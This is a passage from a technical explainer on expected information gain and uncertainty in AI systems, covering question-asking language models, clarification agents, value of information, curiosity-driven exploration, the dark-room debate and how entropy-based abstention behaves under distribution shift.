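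Choudhury and colleagues also tried the calculation in reverse. The model predicted the reply, then guessed the hidden item given that reply, and the program measured entropy over the guesses. This version won only 42 percent of games on average, compared with 71 percent for the original. A model's probability for "yes" is easy to read off, while its probabilities for thousands of possible names tend to be overconfident. The choice of target also matters. When the model is clarifying a request for code, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the program's output, as in EPIG, because two programs with different text can do the same thing.

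The gains were smaller on a vaguer task, in which the model asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. Over 200 simulated users, BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that chose its questions freely, most clearly when a different language model played the user. Scoring questions by the entropy of the reply gave no improvement. A language model both played the users and rated the films, so the result is only weak evidence so far about real viewers.

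### What the calculation costs

The full calculation must cover every combination of action, possible state of the world and possible observation. The robot has as many target points as positions, so the work grows with the number of possible sensor readings times the square of the number of positions. A floor 30 metres square, divided into 15-centimetre cells with headings 2 degrees apart, has 7.2 million combinations of position and heading.

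Fox and colleagues made this manageable by applying the formulas only to the peaks of the belief, such as the six in the run above. This shortcut often cut the number of positions by a factor of more than 10,000, but it doesn't work until the belief has formed a few distinct peaks, so the robot had to start with random movement. Fox and colleagues also calculated in advance the distance each sensor should measure from each point on the map.

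The computation EPIG needs for each candidate grows with the number of networks times the number of target inputs, while BALD needs only one pass over the networks.

Language models are a harder case because each probability requires a run of the model. With 15 possible items and 15 proposed questions, the program needs 225 probabilities for every question it asks, plus more to check the list against earlier replies. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used these settings in their own version of BED-LLM and found that a game took 25 to 36 times as long as with the plain model.

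These systems save computation mostly by considering fewer possibilities, such as a few peaks, 100 dropout samples of a network, or 15 names. The best action may then be missing from the list, as when none of the 15 proposed questions is good. The estimated gain also ignores any state of the world that the sample left out.

### Training a model to ask without the calculation

An alternative is to do the calculation during training, so that the model can later produce good questions directly. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation is spread over all later uses.

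Hartmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more probable, to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to play 20 Questions. The reward for a question was its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM, plus a game score counted over three turns. The game score added 5 points for a correct guess and subtracted 1 for any other question. The models trained on 1,000 items in 20 categories and were tested on animals and plants, which were not among those categories.

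The smaller model's success rate more than doubled in both test categories, while the larger one's rose by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Neither took longer to run than before. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to information gain, because the reward contained only the game score for the first 20 of the 40 training rounds. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of game score and information gain to future work. Part of the smaller model's improvement seems to come from making explicit guesses earlier.

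The same experiment's version of BED-LLM beat the trained models in two of the four combinations of model and category, but with the larger model on animals it did worse than the plain, untrained model, which never happened in the original tests. The results may therefore depend heavily on the model and on details of the program, such as a rule that forced a guess once fewer than three candidates remained.

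The trained models' skill at 20 Questions carried over only a little to a medical test in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1 to 33.4 percent. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often.

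Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a teacher instead of using a reward. The teacher is an ordinary program that keeps explicit beliefs and always asks the question with the highest expected gain. They recorded thousands of its games as training data. One version of the model copied only the teacher's questions and final answers, and another also wrote down the teacher's beliefs at each turn. The three tasks were working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a secret word from letter-by-letter feedback.

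| Measure | Untrained model | Copies actions only | Also writes beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully decoded | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying the teacher's actions was enough for the circuits, where the replies are themselves pieces of the answer, but not for the films. With the films, the student asked fairly informative questions but couldn't turn the replies into a recommendation. A separate program that read the same replies recovered much of the teacher's success.

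To test whether information gain mattered, they also trained students on teachers that asked random questions. These students decoded 50 percent of the circuits, compared with 92 percent for students of the information-gain teacher, and recommended the best film 18 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent. In the word game, the random teachers' students succeeded within three attempts less often but needed no more attempts on average, because the information-gain teacher's students occasionally lost track of the secret word and repeated one guess until the game ended.

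The method requires a teacher that can list every hypothesis and give the probability of each reply, which is rarely possible outside a puzzle. The students also didn't learn to ask good questions in general, since a model trained on two of the tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

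### When should an agent ask the user to clarify?

An agent that books flights or handles returns often starts from a vague request and has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this decision. The clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, works alongside a larger agent. After each tool call, such as a database search, it can ask the user a question or stay silent.

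The training data include what the user really wants, written out as a goal *g* of *L* tokens. The reward for a question is the rise in the model's log-probability of that goal once the user has replied:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log p(g\mid\text{dialogue, question, reply})-\log p(g\mid\text{dialogue})\Big]$$

Silence earns a reward of zero. The reward measures the drop in surprise at the true goal rather than the drop in entropy, so a reply that makes the model more confident of the wrong goal lowers the reward. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the average reward would equal the expected information gain, apart from the division by *L*. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, because with a more helpful user, vague questions would also have earned rewards.

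Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on shop tasks and tested it on 115 new ones and on 50 airline tasks, with five different agents:

| Clarifier | Shop tasks | Airline tasks | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Trained clarifier | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The average success rate over both sets rose from 23.6 to 27.0 percent. Deng and colleagues report 27.3, which doesn't match their results for the individual agents. The increase is small for tests of this size, since one airline task counts for 2 percentage points, but all five agents improved on both sets. The untrained model was larger, but it asked twice as many questions and didn't help.

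As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions one agent could ask, its success rate rose from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent. Missing information may explain only a few of its failures, since it succeeded on 18 percent of tasks when given the user's full request from the start, compared with 15.4 percent when given the vague request.

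The reward formula also mattered on airline tasks. The agent succeeded 17.3 percent of the time with the clarifier rewarded for information gain, 14.3 percent with no clarifier, and 8.0 percent with a clarifier rewarded for how highly another language model rated its questions. On shop tasks, the two clarifiers did equally well with this agent.

### What one step ahead can miss

All of these calculations score an action by how much the next observation should reveal, and ignore what the action would make possible later. Suppose a plain scan has an expected gain of 0.1 bits, and a scan after an injection of contrast dye has an expected gain of 0.9 bits. The injection itself reveals nothing, so a system that looks one step ahead gives it a score of zero, minus its cost, and orders a plain scan instead. If the scans' errors are independent, two plain scans have a total expected gain of at most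 0.2 bits, compared with 0.9 bits for the injection followed by a scan.

A robot faces the same problem when the only distinctive room is far away and every metre of corridor leading there looks alike. Fox and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which considered only the next motor command, could fail to reach such a room. Treating a distant target as a single action solves this, but the robot still doesn't consider what it would do after reaching the target. Fox and colleagues never saw this cause a failure, though they say it could in principle.

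Looking further ahead quickly becomes impractical. With 15 questions and two possible replies to each, a system that plans one step ahead must estimate 15 gains. Planning two steps ahead requires 450 estimates, since each reply leads to 15 further questions, and three steps require 13,500. Fox and colleagues note that optimal exploration is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

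Planning one question ahead can be enough when every question is available from the start and none needs preparation. The teacher in Li, Chang and Garcia's study planned only that far, yet it decoded every circuit within its 18 questions and had usually gathered enough information after 11.

When the order of actions matters, engineers can train a policy on whole sequences in simulation. The University of Washington lecture slides *Active Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* describe a robot dog that had to decide where to look while it approached a football. The inputs to its policy included the entropy of its beliefs about the ball, the goal and its own position, and the rewards depended mainly on whether it scored. It learned to watch the ball on the way and glance at the goal just before lining up the kick. In 45 attempts on the real robot it scored 31 goals, compared with 22 and 15 for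 two hand-written strategies. Neither strategy used expected entropy, so the result doesn't show how much the robot gained by planning beyond the next glance.

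## Is the most informative action the best one?

An action can reduce entropy a great deal without helping anyone decide what to do. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of a disease. Leaving the disease untreated carries a loss of 10, and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 2. Without a test, the doctor shouldn't treat, because the expected loss is 1 without treatment and 1.8 with it. A perfect test would yield 0.47 bits and reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0. A test for blood type, with four equally likely types, would yield 2 bits but wouldn't reduce the expected loss at all if blood type doesn't affect the treatment.

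Restricting the target to the disease solves this example, since the blood type carries no information about it. But information about the right target can also be worthless. A disease test that is right only 60 percent of the time yields 0.01 bits, and a positive result raises the probability of disease to 0.14. Treatment has the lower expected loss only above 0.17, so the doctor would not treat the patient after either result.

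### The value of information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the standard alternative in the early 1960s. The *expected value of sample information* is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after the observation:

$$\text{value}=\min_a\sum_y p(y)\,L(y,a)-\sum_x p(x)\min_a\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,L(y,a)$$

This is information gain with entropy replaced by the uncertainty measure that belongs to the decision's own loss. As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out, it equals the estimated uncertainty reduction for a system that updates by Bayes' rule. For the patient above, the formula gives:

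| Test | Information gain, bits | Expected loss afterward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease test, always right | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Disease test, right 90% of the time | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Disease test, right 60% of the time | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Blood type | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The value is in the same units as the loss, so the doctor can compare it directly with the cost of the test, without having to decide how much a bit is worth in those units.

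Like the one-test rule for abstaining, calculating value one test at a time can miss what two tests would achieve together. For this patient, two tests that are each 60 percent accurate, with independent errors, have a combined value of 0.07, although either test alone has no value. Information gain is at least slightly positive for the first test.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to know the loss. The perfect test would be worth 0.5 if an untreated case carried a loss of 5 instead of 10, and 1.8 if the loss were 30, but its information gain would stay at 0.47 bits. A loss can also leave out something important. If 5 percent of patients will need a transfusion so urgently that not knowing their blood type carries a loss of 40, the blood test is worth 2, twice as much as the perfect disease test.

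In principle, preferences that satisfy a few axioms of rationality determine the loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the loss can be hard to specify in practice, and mentions the option of treating it as random. The doctor could, for example, average the value of each test over several plausible losses.

### The noisy television

Some agents go where their current predictions are most uncertain, without calculating the expected gain. Engineers use this approach in reinforcement learning when rewards are rare, such as when an agent gets none until it reaches the exit of a maze. They add a curiosity reward equal to the surprise of each new observation under the agent's own model.

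Suppose a closed room contains one of 16 equally likely pictures, and a television shows one of 16 pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. The first look into the room gives 4 bits of surprise and later looks give none. Every press of the button gives another 4 bits, so an agent that seeks surprise never leaves the television, which is known as the *noisy TV problem*. An agent that knew the television was random and sought expected information gain about its surroundings would look into the room once and ignore the television.

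In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents to cross a maze of nine rooms, with the only outside reward at the end. Agents never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. When the researchers added such a television and a button to change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time.

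The same study found no such trouble in 48 Atari games, where one version of the curious agent outscored random play in 75 percent of games even though it was never rewarded for points. But Burda and colleagues note that the problem doesn't require true randomness, since a predictable event can look like noise if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or information is missing.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber identified the noisy-TV problem in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward prediction errors that shrink over time. The error on a noisy television never shrinks, so the agent should stop watching it. This works only if the agent can measure its progress accurately.

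*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several rewards in an environment with both predictable and random cells. When the reward was raw prediction error, the error of the agent's model levelled off between 5.5 and 5.9, compared with about 2.3 under random exploration. Rewarding the drop in error after a single update could also do worse than random exploration. An update can make the model fit the random picture it has just seen, which earns a reward but doesn't help the model predict the next picture.

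Another method, random network distillation, rewards the agent when one network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network for the same observation. That output contains no randomness, but every new random picture is still unfamiliar, so the agent is attracted to noise here too, as *Curiosity-Critic* found.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) try to measure progress more reliably by training a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the second network predicts an average, a single unusual observation has less influence on the predicted error.

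They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least proportional to the information gained about the model's parameters, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the relationship monotone, but the proof gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a larger reward need not mean a larger gain. In their experiments, the method explored more of a 3D maze than its competitors and earned more reward in noisy Atari games. Hou and colleagues nevertheless describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

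Even a perfect measure of learning progress doesn't measure whether what the agent learns is useful. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes curiosity as using prediction error to estimate the value of information, which fails for the noisy television because its prediction error is high but its information has no value. If the television instead played the same long film every day, an agent could learn to predict it fully, gaining thousands of bits of information without getting closer to the exit.

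### The dark room

Rewarding an agent for low future entropy can lead it to avoid information. If the entropy is over the agent's own future observations, the agent can make them more predictable by observing less. A household robot rewarded for predictable camera images could face a blank wall, or shut the doors so that nobody walks past. When the entropy is instead over something fixed, such as a diagnosis, an exact Bayesian agent can't expect to become more certain by observing less.

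Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated this question mainly in connection with *active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that organisms perceive and act to minimise free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Critics object that an animal's best strategy would then be to find a dark, silent room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) argues that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest evenly among 16 street scenes. A permanently dark room has an entropy of 0 bits, and a street that shows the 16 scenes equally often has an entropy of 4 bits. But under the agent's model, each moment of darkness carries 6.6 bits of surprise and each street scene carries 4.0. To minimize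 surprise, the agent should go outside, while a cave animal that expects darkness should stay in the dark.

The answer works only if the agent keeps expecting the street. If it learned from what it saw, it would soon give darkness a probability near 1, and its surprise would drop almost to zero. In the same paper, which is written as a conversation, Thornton raises a related objection: if the theory allows an agent no expectations, it predicts that the agent will go to the dark room, but if it allows any at all, it can account for any behaviour and becomes true by definition.

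Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection that an agent that minimizes prediction error would stay in a dark room. In *The Dark Room Problem*, they argue that hunger wouldn't drive the agent out, because hunger in a room without food is easy to predict. An innate expectation of eating might drive it out if evidence could never revise that expectation, but people who fast or go on hunger strike do seem to revise it. They add that explaining every action by a prediction that one will act that way is either false or empty.

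Proponents gave two replies. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents need optimistic predictions about their own states, such as having adequate blood sugar, and hold some of them firmly enough to act on them instead of revising them. They explain the hunger striker by arguing that experience can change how firmly an agent holds each prediction.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely on information gain instead. An agent that plans ahead minimises *expected free energy*, which in one common form is the expected surprise of its observations minus the expected information gain. Suppose the dark room has 2 bits of surprise and nothing to learn, while the street has 4 bits of surprise and an expected gain of 3 bits. The expected free energy is then 1 bit for the street and 2 for the room, so the agent leaves the room. Once it has learned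 all it can about the street, the street's value rises to 4 bits and the agent returns. Curiosity therefore keeps an agent out of the room only while there is something left to learn. After that, its expectations have to keep it out.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond that what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants, so the first reply brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. That reply also makes pessimism hard to explain. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much may ask friends to stop them, though the theory implies that the prediction should encourage them to drink. Sun and Firestone object that the second reply never specifies how far ahead an agent plans. Seth and colleagues accept that the approach may not explain riding rollercoasters in detail, but they regard the free energy principle as a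 framework for producing testable models, not a hypothesis in itself.

The dispute matters less to engineers than to psychologists. An engineer can write the desired observations into an agent's model as fixed expectations, and the agent will then act to bring them about. This solves the dark room problem, but the expectations serve as a loss function, and the engineer has to choose them just as carefully.

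### Holding on to a wrong belief

Even when entropy measures uncertainty about the right unknown, a system that chooses one question at a time can be slow to correct a mistake. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to a false hypothesis and 0.1 to the true one. As evidence for the truth comes in, entropy rises at first and stays above its starting value until the probability of the true hypothesis passes 0.9, so most of the progress toward the truth looks like a setback by this measure.

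Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, argue that a system that always picks the question with the lowest expected entropy can get stuck on a wrong belief. In one of their examples, the system must work out which of two models describes a curve, and the first two measurements happen to raise the wrong model's probability to about 90 percent. Under the entropy rule, the system then chooses another measurement very close to the existing ones.

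They propose to choose the question that should change the system's beliefs most, in either direction. Expected information gain is the average divergence of the updated beliefs *p*(*θ* | *x*) from the old ones *p*(*θ*). Their criterion, *MaxCE*, swaps the two:

$$\text{MaxCE}=\sum_x p(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x)\big)$$

This differs only by a constant from the expected cross-entropy between old and updated beliefs, which gives the method its name. The two criteria can rank questions differently, as for these two, when the true hypothesis starts at 0.1:

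| Question | Updated probability of the true hypothesis | Expected information gain, bits | MaxCE, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.05 (75% chance) or 0.25 (25%) | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Long shot | 0.09 (99% chance) or 0.999 (1%) | 0.037 | 0.094 |

The percentages are the system's estimates. The hypothesis it rates as less likely is true, so the long shot's actual chance of success is 11 percent, and each attempt adds more evidence for the true hypothesis on average than the gradual question does. MaxCE thus helps protect the system when its favored hypothesis is wrong, but the gradual question would have been better if that hypothesis had been true.

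The trap is also incomplete, because an accurate entropy calculation never ranks a useless question above a useful one. The expected gain is exactly zero for a question that can't distinguish between the hypotheses and positive for any question that can. MaxCE is also flawed. It gives an infinite score to every question with a possible result, however unlikely, that would rule out a hypothesis completely, so it can't rank those questions against each other.

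In their first experiments, Kulick and colleagues generated data from a function of one, two or three variables and gave each method 50 questions to identify which variables mattered. Over 100 runs, MaxCE reduced the entropy over the seven possible answers fastest, followed by the usual entropy rule. Both predicted new data poorly. The best predictions came from a mixture of MaxCE and a rule that samples where predictions are most uncertain. Because the researchers measured progress by entropy, the results don't directly show how often each method found the right answer, and a confident mistake would also have scored well.

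MaxCE offered no advantage on a real data set, where the task was to locate CT images within the body. Neither MaxCE nor the entropy rule reduced entropy quickly over 40 runs, while random sampling did so reliably. The researchers suggest that none of the three candidate models was correct, so both methods kept producing evidence against whichever model was currently favored.

The strongest support for MaxCE comes from a simulated robot that had to discover which parts of a room lock others, such as a key that locks a drawer. The robot began with a probability of 0.7 that each part was independent. Over 50 runs, the entropy rule correctly classified only the three independent parts, which the robot's starting beliefs already classified correctly. Random exploration slowly found some of the locks. MaxCE raised the entropy at first, but after three observations its entropy was lower than the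 entropy rule's. After a few attempts, a real robot using MaxCE also worked out that a key locked an office drawer, though the researchers didn't run the other methods on it.

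## What happens when inputs differ from the training data?

A hospital may keep using a model trained on old data after buying a new scanner, starting to treat a different group of patients or changing its definition of a disease. The model's entropy can then stay low while its error rate climbs. Whether entropy gives any warning depends on what has changed.

### Three ways the data can change

Once training ends, a classifier is a fixed rule that turns an input into probabilities, so its entropy can respond only to the input.

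In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each one stays the same, as when a new scanner produces brighter images. Entropy can reveal this shift only if the model is less certain about the brighter images.

The frequency of outcomes may change instead. Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10 to 40 percent in winter, while X-rays of sick patients and of healthy patients each look the same as before. The odds of pneumonia are now six times higher for every image, so an X-ray to which the model assigns a probability of 0.1 should get 0.4. The model still assigns 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits instead of the correct 0.97. The average entropy over all patients may change because the mix of images has changed, but the entropy of a single image can't reveal the shift.

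The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change. If the hospital adopts a broader definition of pneumonia, some images that used to count as clear will count as pneumonia. The images are the same, so the model's probabilities and their entropy are too. No score computed from the inputs can detect the change, and the hospital can detect it only by comparing predictions with new diagnoses.

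### Certainty far from the data

Even when the inputs do change, entropy can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier uses one blood marker *x*, scaled so that nearly all the training patients lie between −2 and 2, and gives pneumonia a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)):

| Marker *x* | Probability of pneumonia | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
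| 5 | 0.993 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0007 |

No patient in the training data had a marker value near 10, and such a reading might come from a machine that reports in a different unit. The classifier's prediction for this reading is still more confident than for any training patient, because its score keeps rising in a straight line with *x* beyond the range of the training data.

Many neural networks have the same property. A ReLU network uses units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, so it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we start from an input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor *α*, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. From then on, the score of class *k* is

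$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where *v_k* and *a_k* are constants for that region. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from the others in proportion to *α*, so its probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical slopes in the region. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent it. With its scores divided by 2, the blood-marker classifier would reach the same certainty at 20 instead of 10. An abstention rule doesn't help either, because these inputs look like the safest ones to answer.

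The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can find images with high-confidence predictions.

Some models can avoid false certainty far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a bump to the scores around itself, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities and the entropy is close to its maximum. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and said that achieving something similar with a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

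### When the members of an ensemble agree

An ensemble helps if its members extrapolate differently. Suppose half of the members learned a slope of 0.8 for the blood marker and half learned 1.2. At a reading of 10, both halves still give pneumonia a probability above 0.999, and their disagreement is about 0.0001 bits. Every member makes the same error because the training data fixed the direction of the effect.

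Now suppose there is a second marker that was zero for every training patient. Its weight keeps its random starting value, as in Young's linear models, which we take to be 0.5 in half of the members and −0.5 in the other half. For a patient whose first marker is 0 and whose second is 10, half of the members give pneumonia a probability of 0.993 and half give 0.007. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.94 bits comes from disagreement between members, so the ensemble flags the patient as uncertain even though each member's prediction is nearly certain.

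Members therefore tend to disagree where the training data left the answer open, because their predictions there depend on random differences in training. They make the same errors when they all learned a rule from the data that no longer holds. For example, if portable scanners were used mainly for the sickest patients in the training data, every member may have learned to treat the look of a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia. At a new clinic that uses portable scanners for everyone, all the members will then raise the same false alarms. Members can also agree because they all learned to give the same noncommittal prediction, as in Young's two-region example.

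### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on inputs that differ from the training data. The comparison covered a plain network, temperature scaling, dropout sampling, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes, then distorted the test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities each. Other tests used rotated digits, newsgroup posts on new topics, advertising data with scrambled features, and DNA from bacteria absent from the training data.

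The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a model's top probability and its accuracy. The table gives the median over the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
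| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data didn't reliably mean good calibration on distorted data. Ensembles performed best on the harder distortions, though dropout had the lowest calibration error on the advertising data. Five ensemble members were enough for most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage probably doesn't come from size alone.

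Some inputs belonged to none of the classes used in training, so any answer was wrong. When classifiers trained on digits received pictures of letters, most methods gave predictions with very low entropy. In the bacteria test, the researchers mixed the ten species groups from training with 60 that the classifiers had not been trained on. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers with a top probability of at least 0.9 were right.

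### Does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers often recommend ensemble disagreement for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they expect a new kind of image to expose gaps in the model's knowledge rather than label noise. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2025) tested ensemble disagreement against a range of alternatives in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*.

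One family of uncertainty measures starts from the cross-entropy between the prediction in use and the true distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so each measure uses a stand-in for it. The prediction can come from a single network, the ensemble's average, or a randomly chosen member. The stand-in can be one reference network, the average, or every member in turn. This gives nine combinations, each of which splits into the entropy of the prediction and its divergence from the stand-in. The entropy of the averaged prediction is one of the totals, and ordinary ensemble disagreement is one of the divergences.

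Schweighofer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on four sets of small images, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They then tested how well uncertainty scores distinguished new images of the kind used in training from images in another set, across 16 pairings. Total measures, including the entropy of the averaged prediction, did best overall, and a divergence measure came first in only one pairing. The researchers suggest that low label noise in these data sets may explain the result. With little noise, a network is usually uncertain because the image is unfamiliar, and divergence measures miss this uncertainty when all the members share it.

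Divergence measures, which quantify disagreement, did better on subtler changes. They beat the other measures at telling distorted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones at intermediate severities and matched them at the highest. The choice of measure also mattered more on unfamiliar data. Many of the measures ranked CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order, but their rankings of scene photographs had little in common.

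These tests measured whether a score can detect images unlike the training data, which isn't quite the same as detecting when the system's answer is likely to be wrong. They count a slightly blurred photograph as something to detect even if the ensemble still classifies it correctly, although abstaining on it would be a waste. The level of disagreement also depends on the method. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) shifted three tabular data sets toward extreme values, and a different method gave the highest estimate of reducible uncertainty on each. An engineer therefore can't reuse one method's cut-off for another.

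### How a threshold fails

Suppose engineers choose an abstention threshold on 1,000 old cases so that the error rate among answered cases is 5 percent. The hospital then buys a second scanner, which takes 300 of the next 1,000 images. The model is almost as confident about these images as about the others, but half of its answers on them are wrong:

| Cases | Number | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
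|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| New data, old scanner | 700 | 560 | 28 | 80% | 5% |
| New data, new scanner | 300 | 230 | 115 | 77% | 50% |
| All new data | 1,000 | 790 | 143 | 79% | 18% |

The error rate has more than tripled, but coverage has moved by one percentage point. An engineer who monitors only how often the system abstains would see nothing unusual. If the definition of the disease had changed instead, coverage wouldn't have moved at all.

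In other cases, the threshold sends most inputs to people. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained a five-member ensemble on 5,000 ultrasound images and then applied it, with its thresholds unchanged, to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The system referred 84 percent of the new images to a radiologist. The rate on the original data was 31 percent, but under a looser setting for disagreement, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

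The two collections differed in several ways. Malignant nodules made up 71.5 percent of the first and 38.4 percent of the second, and the researchers had cropped the images from boxes in one and from traced outlines in the other. The result shows that the whole system transferred poorly to the second collection, but not which difference caused this.

Results on tissue slides are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models on one cohort of CAMELYON, a collection of slides for cancer detection, and tested them on another. The ensemble's entropy still flagged likely errors, while a single model's uncertainty could be insufficient. Rabanser and Papernot, who also tested CAMELYON slides from an unfamiliar hospital, found that the accuracy of selective prediction fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the shift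 grew. The two findings are compatible, because a score can separate right from wrong answers better than chance on unfamiliar data and still do so less well than on data like its training set.

### Language models that choose from a list

In *SHIFT-JEV*, a preprint from October 2026, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on tasks such as choosing the topic of a news item from a list. They used two scores. One was the top probability, and the other came from a small model trained to predict errors from the entropy, the top probability, its lead over the second option and the number of options. They set thresholds on these scores to keep the error rate at or below 10 percent, using a statistical test with 90 percent confidence. They then applied the thresholds to nine shifted data sets, with three training runs per model, which gave 27 tests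 per model.

| Model | Score | Coverage | Average error rate among answered | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Top probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The two scores ranked errors about equally well. The learned score seems to have performed better because its cut-off carried over better between tasks with very different numbers of options. The 27 tests share questions across runs, so the counts are only a rough guide.

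No uncertainty cut-off could have made the smaller model reliable on the hardest tasks. One task was to match each bank customer's message to one of 77 possible requests, and the model was right 19 percent of the time. On this task and one using financial news, even the most confident 5 percent of its decisions were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time.

In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model abstained on 36 percent of these questions and the larger on only 17 percent. The rates were low partly because the probabilities of the remaining options must still add up to one. If a model gives three options 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002, and the first is removed while the other scores stay the same, the remaining two rise to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.47 bits, the same as for a fairly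 confident answer to an ordinary question.

### Measuring distance from the training data

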